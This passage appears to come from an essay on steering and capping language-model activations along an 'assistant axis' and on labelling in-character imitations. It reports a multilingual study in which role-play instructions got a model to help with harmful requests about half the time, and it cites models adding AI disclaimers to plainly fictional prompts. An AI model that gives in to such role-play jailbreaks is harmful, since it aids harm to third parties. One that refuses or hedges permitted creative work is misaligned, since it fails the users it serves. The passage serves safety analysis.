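Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. The product h·v measures how far the activations lie towards the assistant. If the threshold is 4 and a reply in Tolstoy's voice measures 1, the method adds 3 units in the assistant's direction. It leaves a reply that measures 5 unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would push both replies.

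Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of measurements from 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and some from assigned roles. They had to cap several layers at once to see a useful effect.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested a related method, steering, in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They gave Qwen3-32B harmful requests in nine languages, each with instructions to play a harmful character. The model gave clear and useful help with 51% of the requests. Strong steering towards the assistant persona reduced this to 23%, and steering away from it raised it to 58%. Staying near the assistant persona therefore helps a developer keep the promise about limits, but a developer whose model still helps with almost a quarter of these requests is far from keeping it.

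Capping a model's activations along the axis would probably make its literary imitations less faithful. Yoo and colleagues looked for the words most closely associated with each end of the axis, and found nouns about assistance at one end and mostly Chinese literary terms at the other. In 26 of the 31 languages they studied, the word that best matched the assistant's end was "recommendations" or "policies". Keeping a model away from the literary end may therefore make its imitation of Tolstoy read more like professional advice. Some of his style could survive, because capping leaves every other direction in the activations unchanged, but these experiments tested harmful requests rather than the quality of literary imitation.

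A threshold that works in one setting may not work in another. Yoo and colleagues found that the default assistant's average in English was above the threshold calibrated on English, so capping would not change it. In all 30 other languages, the average was below the threshold, so capping would alter even ordinary answers, most strongly in languages with little text online. The axis also varied between languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate measurements in English. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts without human checks, so poor translations may explain some of the difference.

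Elizabethan or biblical English might cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. A developer who calibrated the threshold on modern chat would have to check that it didn't interfere with harmless archaic prose and still caught harmful replies in that style.

### Labelling the imitation as a performance

A developer can also let the opinions change and tell the reader whose they are. The chatbot could introduce its answer to the neighbour as an imitation of Tolstoy and add that its own advice would be different. This doesn't reduce the value shift, but it gives the neighbour a reason to treat the reply as a depiction of Tolstoy's view rather than as the chatbot's advice.

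Labels work better for moral opinions than for the other two promises. A threatening letter frightens the boy even with a label above it, and a person with a fever may follow bad advice even if it is labelled as a novelist's.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives an example of a light label. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model in the approved reply first says that his policies killed millions of people, then makes the case. The affirmative-action example has no label, so a user could easily mistake the developer's chosen position for the model's own.

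However, a label interrupts the voice. Teknium and colleagues observed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers about being an AI, even when the prompt was clearly fictional, and they counted this as a weakness. A developer could avoid the interruption by putting the label in the interface, beside the reply, but the label would be lost when the neighbour copied the reply into an email.
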